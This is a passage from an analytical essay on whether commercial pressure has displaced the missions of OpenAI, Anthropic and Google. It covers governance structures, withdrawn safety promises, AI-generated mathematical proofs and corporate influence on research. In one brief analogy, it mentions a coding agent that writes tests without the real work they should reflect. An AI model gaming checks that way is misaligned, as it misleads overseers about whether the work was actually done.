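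OpenAI took on investors because its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for enough computing power. They set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could sell stakes but limited the returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, complained that the size of the cap was not transparent. It also drew attention to the charter's "assist clause", which commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence and to help it instead. Honouring that clause would mean giving up much of what the investors had paid for.

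The non-profit's directors could also dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. As Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left.

An independent review blamed the episode on a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. Although people often describe it as money defeating safety, it is better evidence about power. The directors had the legal right to act, but that right did them little good once employees threatened to leave. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey, argues that the biggest threat to a private AI company's mission may come from groups around the company, such as its employees, and not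 from traditional shareholders. Much like Michels's salaried officials, many of OpenAI's employees stood to lose money if the organisation collapsed, because they had a stake in it, although they may simply have trusted Altman more than the board.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The plan would also have ended the non-profit's control, a change OpenAI's leaders described as necessary to attract more investment. Critics objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan. OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025, after making 20 concessions to the attorneys general, by the count of Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against the original plan.

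The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. When those directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission. A safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's thresholds. Investors put money in without getting everything that OpenAI's leaders had said investors needed. But the company's earlier structure had not been enough to guarantee these terms, and outsiders with legal authority secured them.

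A weakness of the arrangement is that the two boards have nearly the same members. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the first year, nine of the foundation's 11 directors are also directors of the company. The foundation also owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. A safety delay that reduced the company's value by 1% would therefore cost the foundation about $2.2 billion. Its directors could argue in good faith that the money would do more for humanity than the delay, and so judge the mission by the share price without noticing any conflict.

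### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, sued over the change. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he accused Altman and Altman's deputy of turning the organisation into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict.

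The verdict against Elon Musk cleared an obstacle to OpenAI selling shares. However, Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on whether the company had violated its original non-profit structure. OpenAI's defence relied on time limits of three years for claims of breach of a charitable trust and two years for claims of unjust enrichment. Free Press Journal reports that Musk announced an appeal.

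Three weeks later, OpenAI revealed that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. It had not decided when to go ahead, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

### Anthropic's trust and share sale

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, went public first. It registered its share sale in October 2026 and listed on 19 November. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors have to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

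Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and its stated public benefit, but the law does not set how much weight each gets. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, told Time that this legal form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". The form makes it harder for shareholders to sue directors who put safety before profit, but the public cannot sue directors who do the opposite. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million. For a company worth $500 billion, listing would therefore reduce the holding needed to sue from $10 billion to $2 million. Winning would still be difficult, because courts will accept almost any balance struck by informed and disinterested directors.

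Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It is meant to have five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Outside investors therefore could not outvote the founders on these matters, even if they all demanded a more profitable strategy.

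The pressure could also come from inside the company. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule it (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz, 2026). Both groups own a great deal of Anthropic's stock. They may also care more about its mission than any outside shareholder would, but the trust exists in case they stop caring.

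Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the choice of trustees was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He had also seen no explicit rule that decisions about releasing a dangerous model must go to the board. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough, although the safety committee can step in.

Neither company has to measure the public benefit in any particular way. Experts interviewed by the Associated Press for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought Anthropic's filing gave it wide leeway in how to do so. A company can therefore report growing revenue to the nearest million while its directors rely on their own impressions of whether humanity is better off.

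### Two promises withdrawn

A promise to "benefit humanity" is too vague for anyone to show that a company has broken it. More specific promises are easier to check, and Anthropic and Google have each withdrawn an important one.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer promises to pause alone. It now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports, and recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would set the pace. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the registration statement. On this reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

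The argument may be correct, but it is also the one we would expect from the model of two competing laboratories, in which a laboratory that holds back loses money to one that does not. A promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic gave up its promise as competition was making a pause more expensive.

Google was working on Project Maven, which classified drone video for the US Defense Department, when employees leaked information about it and signed an open letter. Their campaign persuaded managers to leave the project, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In June 2018 Google published AI principles that listed applications it promised not to pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. It removed the list in February 2025. Two senior executives, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change by saying that democracies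 should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

That is a public-interest reason, and Google may have meant it. But OpenAI and Anthropic had begun working with defence contractors by then, so the old policy was also becoming more costly. Google has published nothing that shows which consideration was decisive.

### Lévesque's comparison

Maroussia Lévesque, who teaches law and AI at Queen's University in Canada, has used these differences between companies to examine whether legal structure affects conduct. Lévesque's study, a guest report for the AI Now Institute published on the day Anthropic listed, compares the business structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies have done. OpenAI has changed its structure twice, which also allows a comparison over time.

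| Company | Legal form | Who chooses the directors | Formal duty to the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Ordinary for-profit company | Shareholders | None beyond its own published principles |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit | The non-profit chooses all of them | Balance interests, but consider only the mission on safety and security |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | The trust chooses four of seven; shareholders, led by the founders, choose three | Balance three interests |

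Lévesque finds that structure alone does not make the companies live up to their missions. All three began from the belief that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, but in Lévesque's view they end up putting financial interest first whenever it conflicts with their missions. The reason is that the cost of training and running AI systems forces them to keep raising money.

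Going public should strengthen that pressure, according to the summary in *Coming Soon*, AI Now's announcement of the study. But it also gives advocates two ways to influence companies: shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies. The second looks more promising. Investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important, so a specific false statement about safety testing could be expensive. A general aspiration would probably not be grounds for a suit. Google featured "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the phrase was never legally binding.

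Activist shareholders at Anthropic will face founders with 50.1% of the votes in any ordinary vote, so they can embarrass the company but not outvote the founders. Shareholder activism can also work against the mission, because investors who want higher profits can organise too.

The AI Now Institute describes its work as expert analysis in the public interest, and it also campaigns against the power of large AI companies. Its *A Roadmap for Action* urges advocates to target the ways the industry works against ordinary people. This campaigning is a reason to look closely at which conflicts Lévesque counts, but it doesn't justify dismissing the study. The companies' accounts of themselves come from people with far more money at stake.

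The study's two conclusions also need different amounts of evidence. One clear case of a company with a special structure putting money first is enough to show that structure does not guarantee good conduct, but Lévesque would need to rule out every exception to show that companies always put money first.

### The case for raising money

The companies' main reply is that frontier research takes capital, and that a laboratory without it has no influence over how AI develops. DeepMind solved this problem by selling itself to Google, which Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) calls "a parent company that prints cash". OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep persuading investors to fund them.

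Anthropic's accounts support the argument up to a point. In the first nine months of 2026 it made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, less than 4% of its $33.2 billion revenue. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. It was not struggling to survive, but it had committed itself to about $800 billion of computing power, or about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic needs the money to stay at the frontier, so how far the need excuses its decisions depends on whether staying there serves the mission.

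Making money may well help an AI company pursue its mission. A company with an advanced model can study that model's faults and show rivals that safety measures are affordable, while one that drops out can only give advice. But this reasoning can justify almost any commercial decision, and the German socialists defended their concessions in the same way. A company could answer this objection by stating in advance when it would give up revenue, and Anthropic's original policy on pausing came close to doing so.

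The companies can also point out that an organisation may revise its purpose openly, as the March of Dimes did. OpenAI announced its restructuring almost a year ahead, and two attorneys general examined it, but early donors who disagreed with the change could not get their money back. Musk's own AI company, xAI, was less open. It became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and dropped that status in May 2024, but still claimed the status in court a year later, as the Future of Life Institute (2026) reports.

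Some critics accept that frontier AI needs enormous sums and conclude that private companies should not build it. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded out of fear of corporate AI and then gave in to the same market incentives. They propose turning the companies into government agencies that produce AI as a public good, which would remove the need to please shareholders. But the agencies would still need budgets, and they could also be prone to goal displacement, which Merton described by studying bureaucracies.

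### Decisions that cost money

If companies always put money first, there should be no cases of one knowingly giving it up for its mission. There are several candidates.

Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, which it says cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. The company insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the department declared it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other government contractors. Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

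The two refusals are stronger evidence than the pledges because they affected what Anthropic sold and to whom. A donation leaves the business as it was, and gives the recipients a reason to want a higher share price. But none of these decisions was a pure sacrifice. Banning Chinese customers also made it harder for competitors to copy Anthropic's models, and publicly opposing the Pentagon may have helped the company recruit staff and win over consumers. Anthropic could not have known that these gains would cover the cost, so the refusals still count against the claim that every conflict between mission and money is resolved in favour of money.

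Google, an ordinary for-profit company, withdrew from Project Maven, a military project, because its employees objected. This also weakens the case for crediting Anthropic's behaviour to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI in 2023, employees used the same kind of pressure to bring back the chief executive whom a mission-minded board had dismissed. A company's employees and what they want may affect its behaviour more than its charter does.

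### Too few companies to compare

These cases cannot show how much a company's structure matters. Founders who worry about AI are more likely both to set up a trust and to refuse a contract, so Anthropic might have behaved the same way without its trust. The effects of OpenAI's changes of form are hard to isolate because the changes coincided with the success of ChatGPT, fiercer competition and a turnover of directors. A safeguard can also work without outsiders knowing, for example when managers drop a risky plan because they expect the trustees to object.

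Fortune (2026) describes a Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, who could find only three for-profit companies that had ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. They are OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose arrangement ended in open conflict with its parent company, Unilever. If we count OpenAI's crisis as a second failure, two of the three arrangements have failed. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying failure rate runs from about 9% to 99%.

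According to Governance Intelligence, Fried and Reiter argue that letting investors override the guardians protects investors from serious losses but may weaken the guardians when safety is at stake. A company that wants outside capital will find it hard to refuse investors this power, since they can invest in a rival that offers it.

Researchers could learn more by studying a larger group of companies, including ordinary ones in the same industry, and listing the conflicts between money and mission before finding out how each one ended. Lévêque and Levillain, two French management scholars, observe that research on corporate purpose has rarely considered how a company's legal form affects how well it keeps to its purpose over time. Anthropic's listing adds a case to follow, because a public company has to report its finances every quarter and disclose any major change to its governance.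 If the trustees ever use their majority to stop a profitable release, that would be the first direct evidence that the structure can work as its designers intended.

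## Mathematics in 2026: solved problems or understanding

Some of the most respected mathematicians say outright that a proxy has replaced the goal in their field. They object to how AI companies use famous unsolved problems to show what their models can do. In most other cases, outsiders can only infer from memos and withdrawn promises that a measure has replaced a company's purpose.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, and on 1 August the company announced results on ten more problems, as Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, according to Live Science's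 *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

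### The Fields Medallists' argument

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration against using the subject's problems as a benchmark. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September. The medallists argue that famous problems used to be landmarks because solving one was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. Solving the problem, they write, was "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

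The medallists describe a mainly causal form of Goodhart's law, though they do not mention the law itself. Solutions went together with understanding because people could rarely find one without the other. A company that uses a machine to produce a solution gets it without the understanding that usually leads to it, just as the coding agent writes tests without the careful work they normally indicate. The failure is also partly extremal, because mathematicians learned to trust the link between solutions and understanding when people solved famous problems a few at a time, not by the hundred.

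The regressional effect probably contributes too. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372 of them, or 9%. The problems solved first probably include many that needed fewer new ideas than their reputations suggested. The companies also have aims of their own, as in adversarial Goodhart. Mathematicians had publicly ranked their problems by prestige, so anyone looking for publicity knew which ones to solve.

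Tao and colleagues also complain in the declaration that companies rush to announce results before anyone has isolated the new methods, credited earlier work or written a proper account. The Navier–Stokes result led to a dispute over credit. Live Science reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up a method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denied having seen that work.

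The medallists' boldest claim is a prediction that mass-produced answers could "destroy fertile ground", partly because students develop their skills on open problems. Timothy Gowers, one of their critics, tells a childhood story which suggests that students can learn from solved problems too. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began with cubes, unaware that Euler had settled that case over 200 years earlier. He failed but learned a good deal about sequences. A student today could learn in the same way from a problem that AI has solved, but only if they resist asking for the answer.

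### Who steers the discipline

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), written after a conference in the Netherlands, had already raised a related worry in June. It warned that researchers might start to choose questions because machines can tackle them rather than because experts consider them deep. It also warned that universities and funders might reward the use of AI for its own sake. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration.

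This kind of displacement would begin earlier than the one the medallists describe. If a department steers its students towards problems that suit AI, the proxy has already influenced what they study before they prove any results.

Alper and colleagues also explain why mathematics appeals to AI developers. A program can check a formal proof without human help, so developers can generate enormous numbers of problems and use the checks as feedback in training. They hope that a model trained this way will reason better in general. Mathematicians took a solved problem as a proxy for understanding, while companies take it as a proxy for general ability. It can be a good proxy for ability even when it is a poor one for understanding, because a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would be very capable even if nobody learned from the proof.

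### Was understanding the goal?

Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, declined to sign the September declaration. He has had early access to OpenAI's models but has never taken payment from the company. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) places mathematicians on a spectrum from those who value understanding mainly as a means of solving problems to those who solve problems in order to understand. If both attitudes are legitimate, the field had no single goal for a proxy to displace.

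Gowers concedes that the medallists can coherently answer that the community's purpose is collective understanding even if many individuals love solving problems. Goal displacement concerns what institutions pursue, so with this answer their argument largely holds. AI also probably does not give problem-solvers what they want. Gowers became a mathematician hoping to solve famous problems himself, and a machine's solution does not fulfil that hope.

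The number theorist and geometer Daniel Litt agrees that mathematicians have no common goal, but doubts that proving theorems was ever the goal. In *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), he points out that a computer could prove endless theorems that nobody wanted by applying the rules of logic to the axioms, with no attention to meaning. To address the view that the goal is to answer interesting questions, he also imagines a machine that picks such questions and explains its answers beautifully. Even this machine would not, in itself, produce human understanding.

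The medallists' goal also predates current AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the geometer Bill Thurston, who died in 2012: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

But if theorems displaced understanding, mathematicians may be responsible. *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes a reply by M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, who agrees that understanding matters most. He objects that universities have long judged people by their publications, and finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. OpenAI never adopted mathematical understanding as its purpose, so its behaviour is better described as a conflict of aims. Goal displacement is a better description of what journals and hiring committees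 do when they use publications as a substitute for understanding.

### Does understanding have to stay the same?

The other reply comes from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind (not the philosopher who writes about value capture). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that people's idea of understanding keeps changing. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians routinely build on theorems they have not fully understood, and formally checked machine proofs would give them more to build on. He also argues that finding out that a celebrated problem needs only enough computing power would itself be a discovery.

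Nguyen compares this with finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge. Satellites now give anyone their position, and nobody regrets the convenience. The comparison fits people who only need an answer better than those who hope to use the idea behind a proof elsewhere. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), expects the October results to have practical uses once mathematicians understand the new ideas, unless people are content to let AI understand and apply them instead. How much mathematics loses when people do not understand a proof therefore depends partly on how well AI can use the proof without them.

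Nguyen expects people to read the proofs. Interpreting them may take "a village of mathematicians", which would force the field to decide what is worth understanding. The medallists also want that work done, but doubt it will happen if answers keep arriving faster.

### Whose decisions matter

Tao and colleagues write that the outcome will largely depend on the people who control the technology. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen replies that they give no argument for this, and that he expects more to depend on how well mathematicians adapt. Mathematicians can give jobs and promotions to people who explain what an AI system has proved. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (2026), Calegari similarly urges mathematicians to concentrate on hiring, publishing and training, over which they have far more control than over trillion-dollar companies.

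Mathematicians also use the technology outside the companies' own projects. An anonymous tenure-track mathematician, whose essay appears in the blog collection Planet Musings (2026), solved enough open problems in a month with ChatGPT's Pro model to release ten papers in a semester. The writer thinks doing so would clearly be wrong, but the usual standards for tenure reward it. Even if OpenAI stopped announcing results, mathematicians with the same incentives could keep producing them.

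Deciding what departments should reward instead is harder. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation" much as for a new proof. The anonymous writer objects that AI already explains proofs very well, so written explanations could fail as a proxy for the same reason as proofs. The writer would rather judge people by how they discuss mathematics face to face at workshops. That would be harder to automate, but it would rely on personal impressions, which many institutions adopted metrics to avoid. Litt advises against rewarding whatever AI currently does badly, because models improve faster than universities change.

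Cowen's objection is a strong guide to what mathematicians should do, but company decisions still affect how much work they face. Calegari found "tremendous ideas" in OpenAI's October papers but called them "atrociously written", and Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used. Clearer papers would have saved specialists a lot of time. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 031* that Tao has since publicised a community project to revise the October papers.

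### Has understanding suffered?

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI is not just collecting counterexamples. But the number of solved problems is a proxy for understanding, and it doesn't measure how many people understand the new proofs.

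Disclosure rates are not much better as evidence. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share had been only 4% in April, and that 6% of August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Some of the rise may reflect greater openness, since the Leiden Declaration urged mathematicians in June to disclose their tools. And an author who used AI to get past a difficult step may understand the subject better for it.

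The work mathematicians do on a proof after it appears is more informative. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long a certain logic problem takes to solve. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Simplifying a proof usually requires someone to see which parts matter, although AI may have helped the researchers with this too.

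Number theorists also quickly used the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis included in OpenAI's October release. It limits how much the number of primes up to *n* can differ from a standard estimate. In Planet Musings, the mathematician John Baez describes a 199-page proof that this error grows barely faster than *n* to the power 7/8, and a much simpler 49-page proof of a weaker bound with the exponent 11/12. Within weeks, Dean Cureton and Jesse Thorner had extended the idea to a large family of related functions, and three other mathematicians had written about its applications.

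Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis then lowered the power to just above 1/2. Both earlier bounds for the primes were out of date within seven weeks, before most mathematicians could have studied them. The work on related functions was not wasted, because those results do not follow from the Riemann hypothesis alone.

Famous results like these attract readers even when they are badly written up. The physicist Matt Strassler, also in Planet Musings, found most of the October papers so long and difficult that "they seem pretty useless", and thinks there are too few experts to check and summarise them all. Others learned something at once. Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), was stunned to find one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two completely different problems.

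### More proofs and fewer readers

Gowers argues that mathematicians may absorb more new results in total even if they absorb a smaller share of them. He imagines 1,000 important results a year spread across the subject. Each group of specialists might want to understand about 30 of them, which would be a lot of work but perhaps not impossible.

Suppose mathematicians used to produce 100 important results a year and properly absorb 80. If AI raises the total to 1,000 and helps people absorb 150, the share absorbed falls from 80% to 15%, but people understand almost twice as many results and can choose the most interesting ones. If instead fewer people become mathematicians and they can absorb only 60 results, they understand less than before despite having ten times as many proofs.

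This second outcome is close to what Gowers fears most. He is not sure he would have become a mathematician without the dream of solving a famous problem, and worries that people like him will no longer want to do a PhD. Although he refused to sign, he is close to the medallists on this point. They disagree mainly about whether slowing the flow of solutions would help. Gowers sees no chance that the effect on mathematics will persuade companies to hold back their models. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the field should protect people's ability to understand mathematics rather than keep problems unsolved.

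A fair test would compare a random sample of AI solutions with pre-2026 human solutions to similarly important problems. Two years after each solution appeared, examiners could ask specialists to explain its main idea without AI, and check whether anyone had used the method on another problem. If AI solutions did as well as human ones, solving would still be a good proxy for understanding. If they did worse individually but added more understanding in total, Gowers would be right about the bargain. If total understanding fell, that would support the medallists, especially if the number of new doctoral students had fallen too.

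Testing Cowen's view requires comparing departments. They all face the same AI companies, so if understanding holds up only in departments that have started to reward it, their own choices matter a great deal. This comparison may soon be possible, because in October 32 mathematicians at a Harvard summit published suggestions for hiring and review that departments could adopt immediately.

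## Who sets the direction of AI research

AI companies have long been part of AI research. They employ many of its leading researchers, own most of the computing power and build the systems that others study. Critics conclude that commercial aims have displaced scientific and social ones. Much of their evidence consists of counts of papers and models, which are better evidence of who does which work than of whether anyone has abandoned an earlier aim.

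### The reasons that papers give

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined what researchers present as valuable in the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line. They noted every quality the paper presented as desirable and whether the paper linked its project to a need outside the field.

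Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no social need. Another 17 named one without explaining how the work would help, 11 gave some explanation, and four gave a rigorous one. Two of the 100 mentioned possible harm. Performance was treated as a merit in 96 papers and efficiency in 84. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

Over the same decade, the share of the most-cited papers with a company author rose from 24% to 55%, and the share with a company author or company funding rose from 45% to 79%. Companies were more prominent among these papers than at the two conferences overall, where about a third of all papers had a company author in 2019.

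The coding was careful, with pairs of researchers independently coding 40% of the papers. Their agreement about social need was 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. But the most-cited papers tend to introduce general methods, which rarely serve one particular need. Birhane and colleagues point out that researchers also write introductions to win over reviewers. A team that hopes to detect tumours with a faster image classifier may not mention tumours because reviewers care about speed.

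Birhane and colleagues argue that these values help concentrate power, since a contest over performance and scale favours whoever has the most data and computers. The growth in corporate ties fits this argument, but it does not show that companies caused the priorities. The 68% figure covers both periods together, so it can't show whether authors mentioned social needs less often as companies became more involved. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) uses software to extend this kind of study, but leaves the link between values and funding to future work.

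### Has the field narrowed?

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) measured the variety of topics in AI papers on a large preprint archive up to August 2020. Their software grouped words from the abstracts into 557 usable topics. One of their measures amounts to the chance that two randomly chosen papers share a topic. With four equally popular topics, that chance is 25%. If one topic has 70% of the papers and the other three have 10% each, the chance rises to 52%, which means the field is less diverse.

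A second measure also accounts for how different the topics are, so a field split between image recognition and logic scores as more diverse than one split between image recognition and video. On both measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. The deep-learning boom therefore broadened AI research at first. The main result is that this broadening stopped, though some of the researchers' further checks showed a decline.

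Klinger and colleagues compared equal samples of AI papers published after 2015 and found that those involving companies covered a less diverse range of topics on every measure. Companies specialised in areas such as language, recommendation systems, advertising and deep learning hardware. Universities did relatively more research on health and on the ethical and legal implications of AI.

The comparison of individual organisations was less clear. After allowing for the year and the number of papers, companies had narrower research agendas on eight of nine versions of the measures, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level on only two. Although the margins of error were wide, some of the narrowest institutions were famous universities, including Stanford and MIT, so corporate ownership is not the only possible source of a narrow agenda.

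Narrowing can be harmful even if the dominant method is good. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers favour the dominant technology although society would benefit if some of them kept working on an alternative. Suppose a year's work on the dominant method is worth 10, all of which the researcher receives in pay and reputation. A year on a neglected method has a one in ten chance of producing something worth 500, but other people would get nine-tenths of the benefit. The neglected method has an expected value of 50 to society but only 5 to the researcher, so the researcher avoids it.

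Deep learning was once neglected too. Many of its central ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, but it became practical on a large scale only in the 2010s, partly thanks to chips designed for video games.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that the variety of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed after 2022, but describes computer science as concentrating on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. It also shows that such measures can mislead. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to be converging rapidly, but much of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, because the papers had become more alike in format rather than subject.

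Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024. It labels 196,000 of them as machine learning, 34,000 as generative AI and 11,500 as logic and reasoning, and a paper can have several labels. Generative AI accounts for only about 13% of publications, and logic and reasoning, though still an active subject, for less than 5%.

### Talent, computing power and models

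In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued in *Science* that industry was coming to dominate the resources for AI research and its results. An MIT Sloan summary said academics were being priced out of deep learning. The share of new American AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. In 2021 companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones.

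Later counts show that industry still dominates model building but is less prominent in published research. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences.

| Industry's share of | Earlier | Latest count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models | 96% of the largest in 2021 | 87 of 95 notable models in 2025 | Ahmed and colleagues; Stanford HAI |
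| The 100 most-cited papers of the year | 17 in 2021 | 6 in 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| Conference papers, by authors | Peak between 2018 and 2021 | Below the peak in 2024 | Coakley and colleagues |

Universities had the fastest growth in AI preprints between 2021 and 2025, according to *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026). This does not necessarily mean that they are regaining control of the field. Coakley and colleagues suggest that as AI became more profitable, companies may have grown more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. In that case, a company could publish fewer papers without losing influence.

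The fall from 17 to 6 also exaggerates the change, because the count seems to leave out papers that companies wrote with universities. Google alone contributed to seven of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that these joint papers have become more common since 2017 and 2018. Publication counts were once a fair measure of who led AI research, but they are less reliable when the leaders stop publishing.

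### What researchers and workers say they want

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. The Decoder reports that 53% came from North America.

*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a forum post, quotes the results on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Of the respondents, 77% gave priority to systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to the direct pursuit of AGI. Most (76%) thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI.

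Respondents could skip topics, and only 36%, or about 170 people, answered the questions for the report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If equally few answered the question about priorities, the 77% would have a margin of error of about six points, which still leaves a clear majority. Bias is a bigger concern, because people who answer such surveys may differ from those who ignore them, and few respondents came from the companies that build the largest models. The question also presented two compatible aims as alternatives, since someone can want to build AGI and want its risks to be acceptable. The answers about scaling predate AI's big results in mathematics in 2026.

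Haupt and colleagues assessed benchmarks using a survey of workers, which gives some evidence of what people outside the field want from AI. Its answers about particular tasks are more useful for setting priorities than views about AGI, because a laboratory can compare them with what it is building. But respondents answered as workers, and might want something else from AI as patients or parents.

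### Acemoglu on "distorted intelligence"

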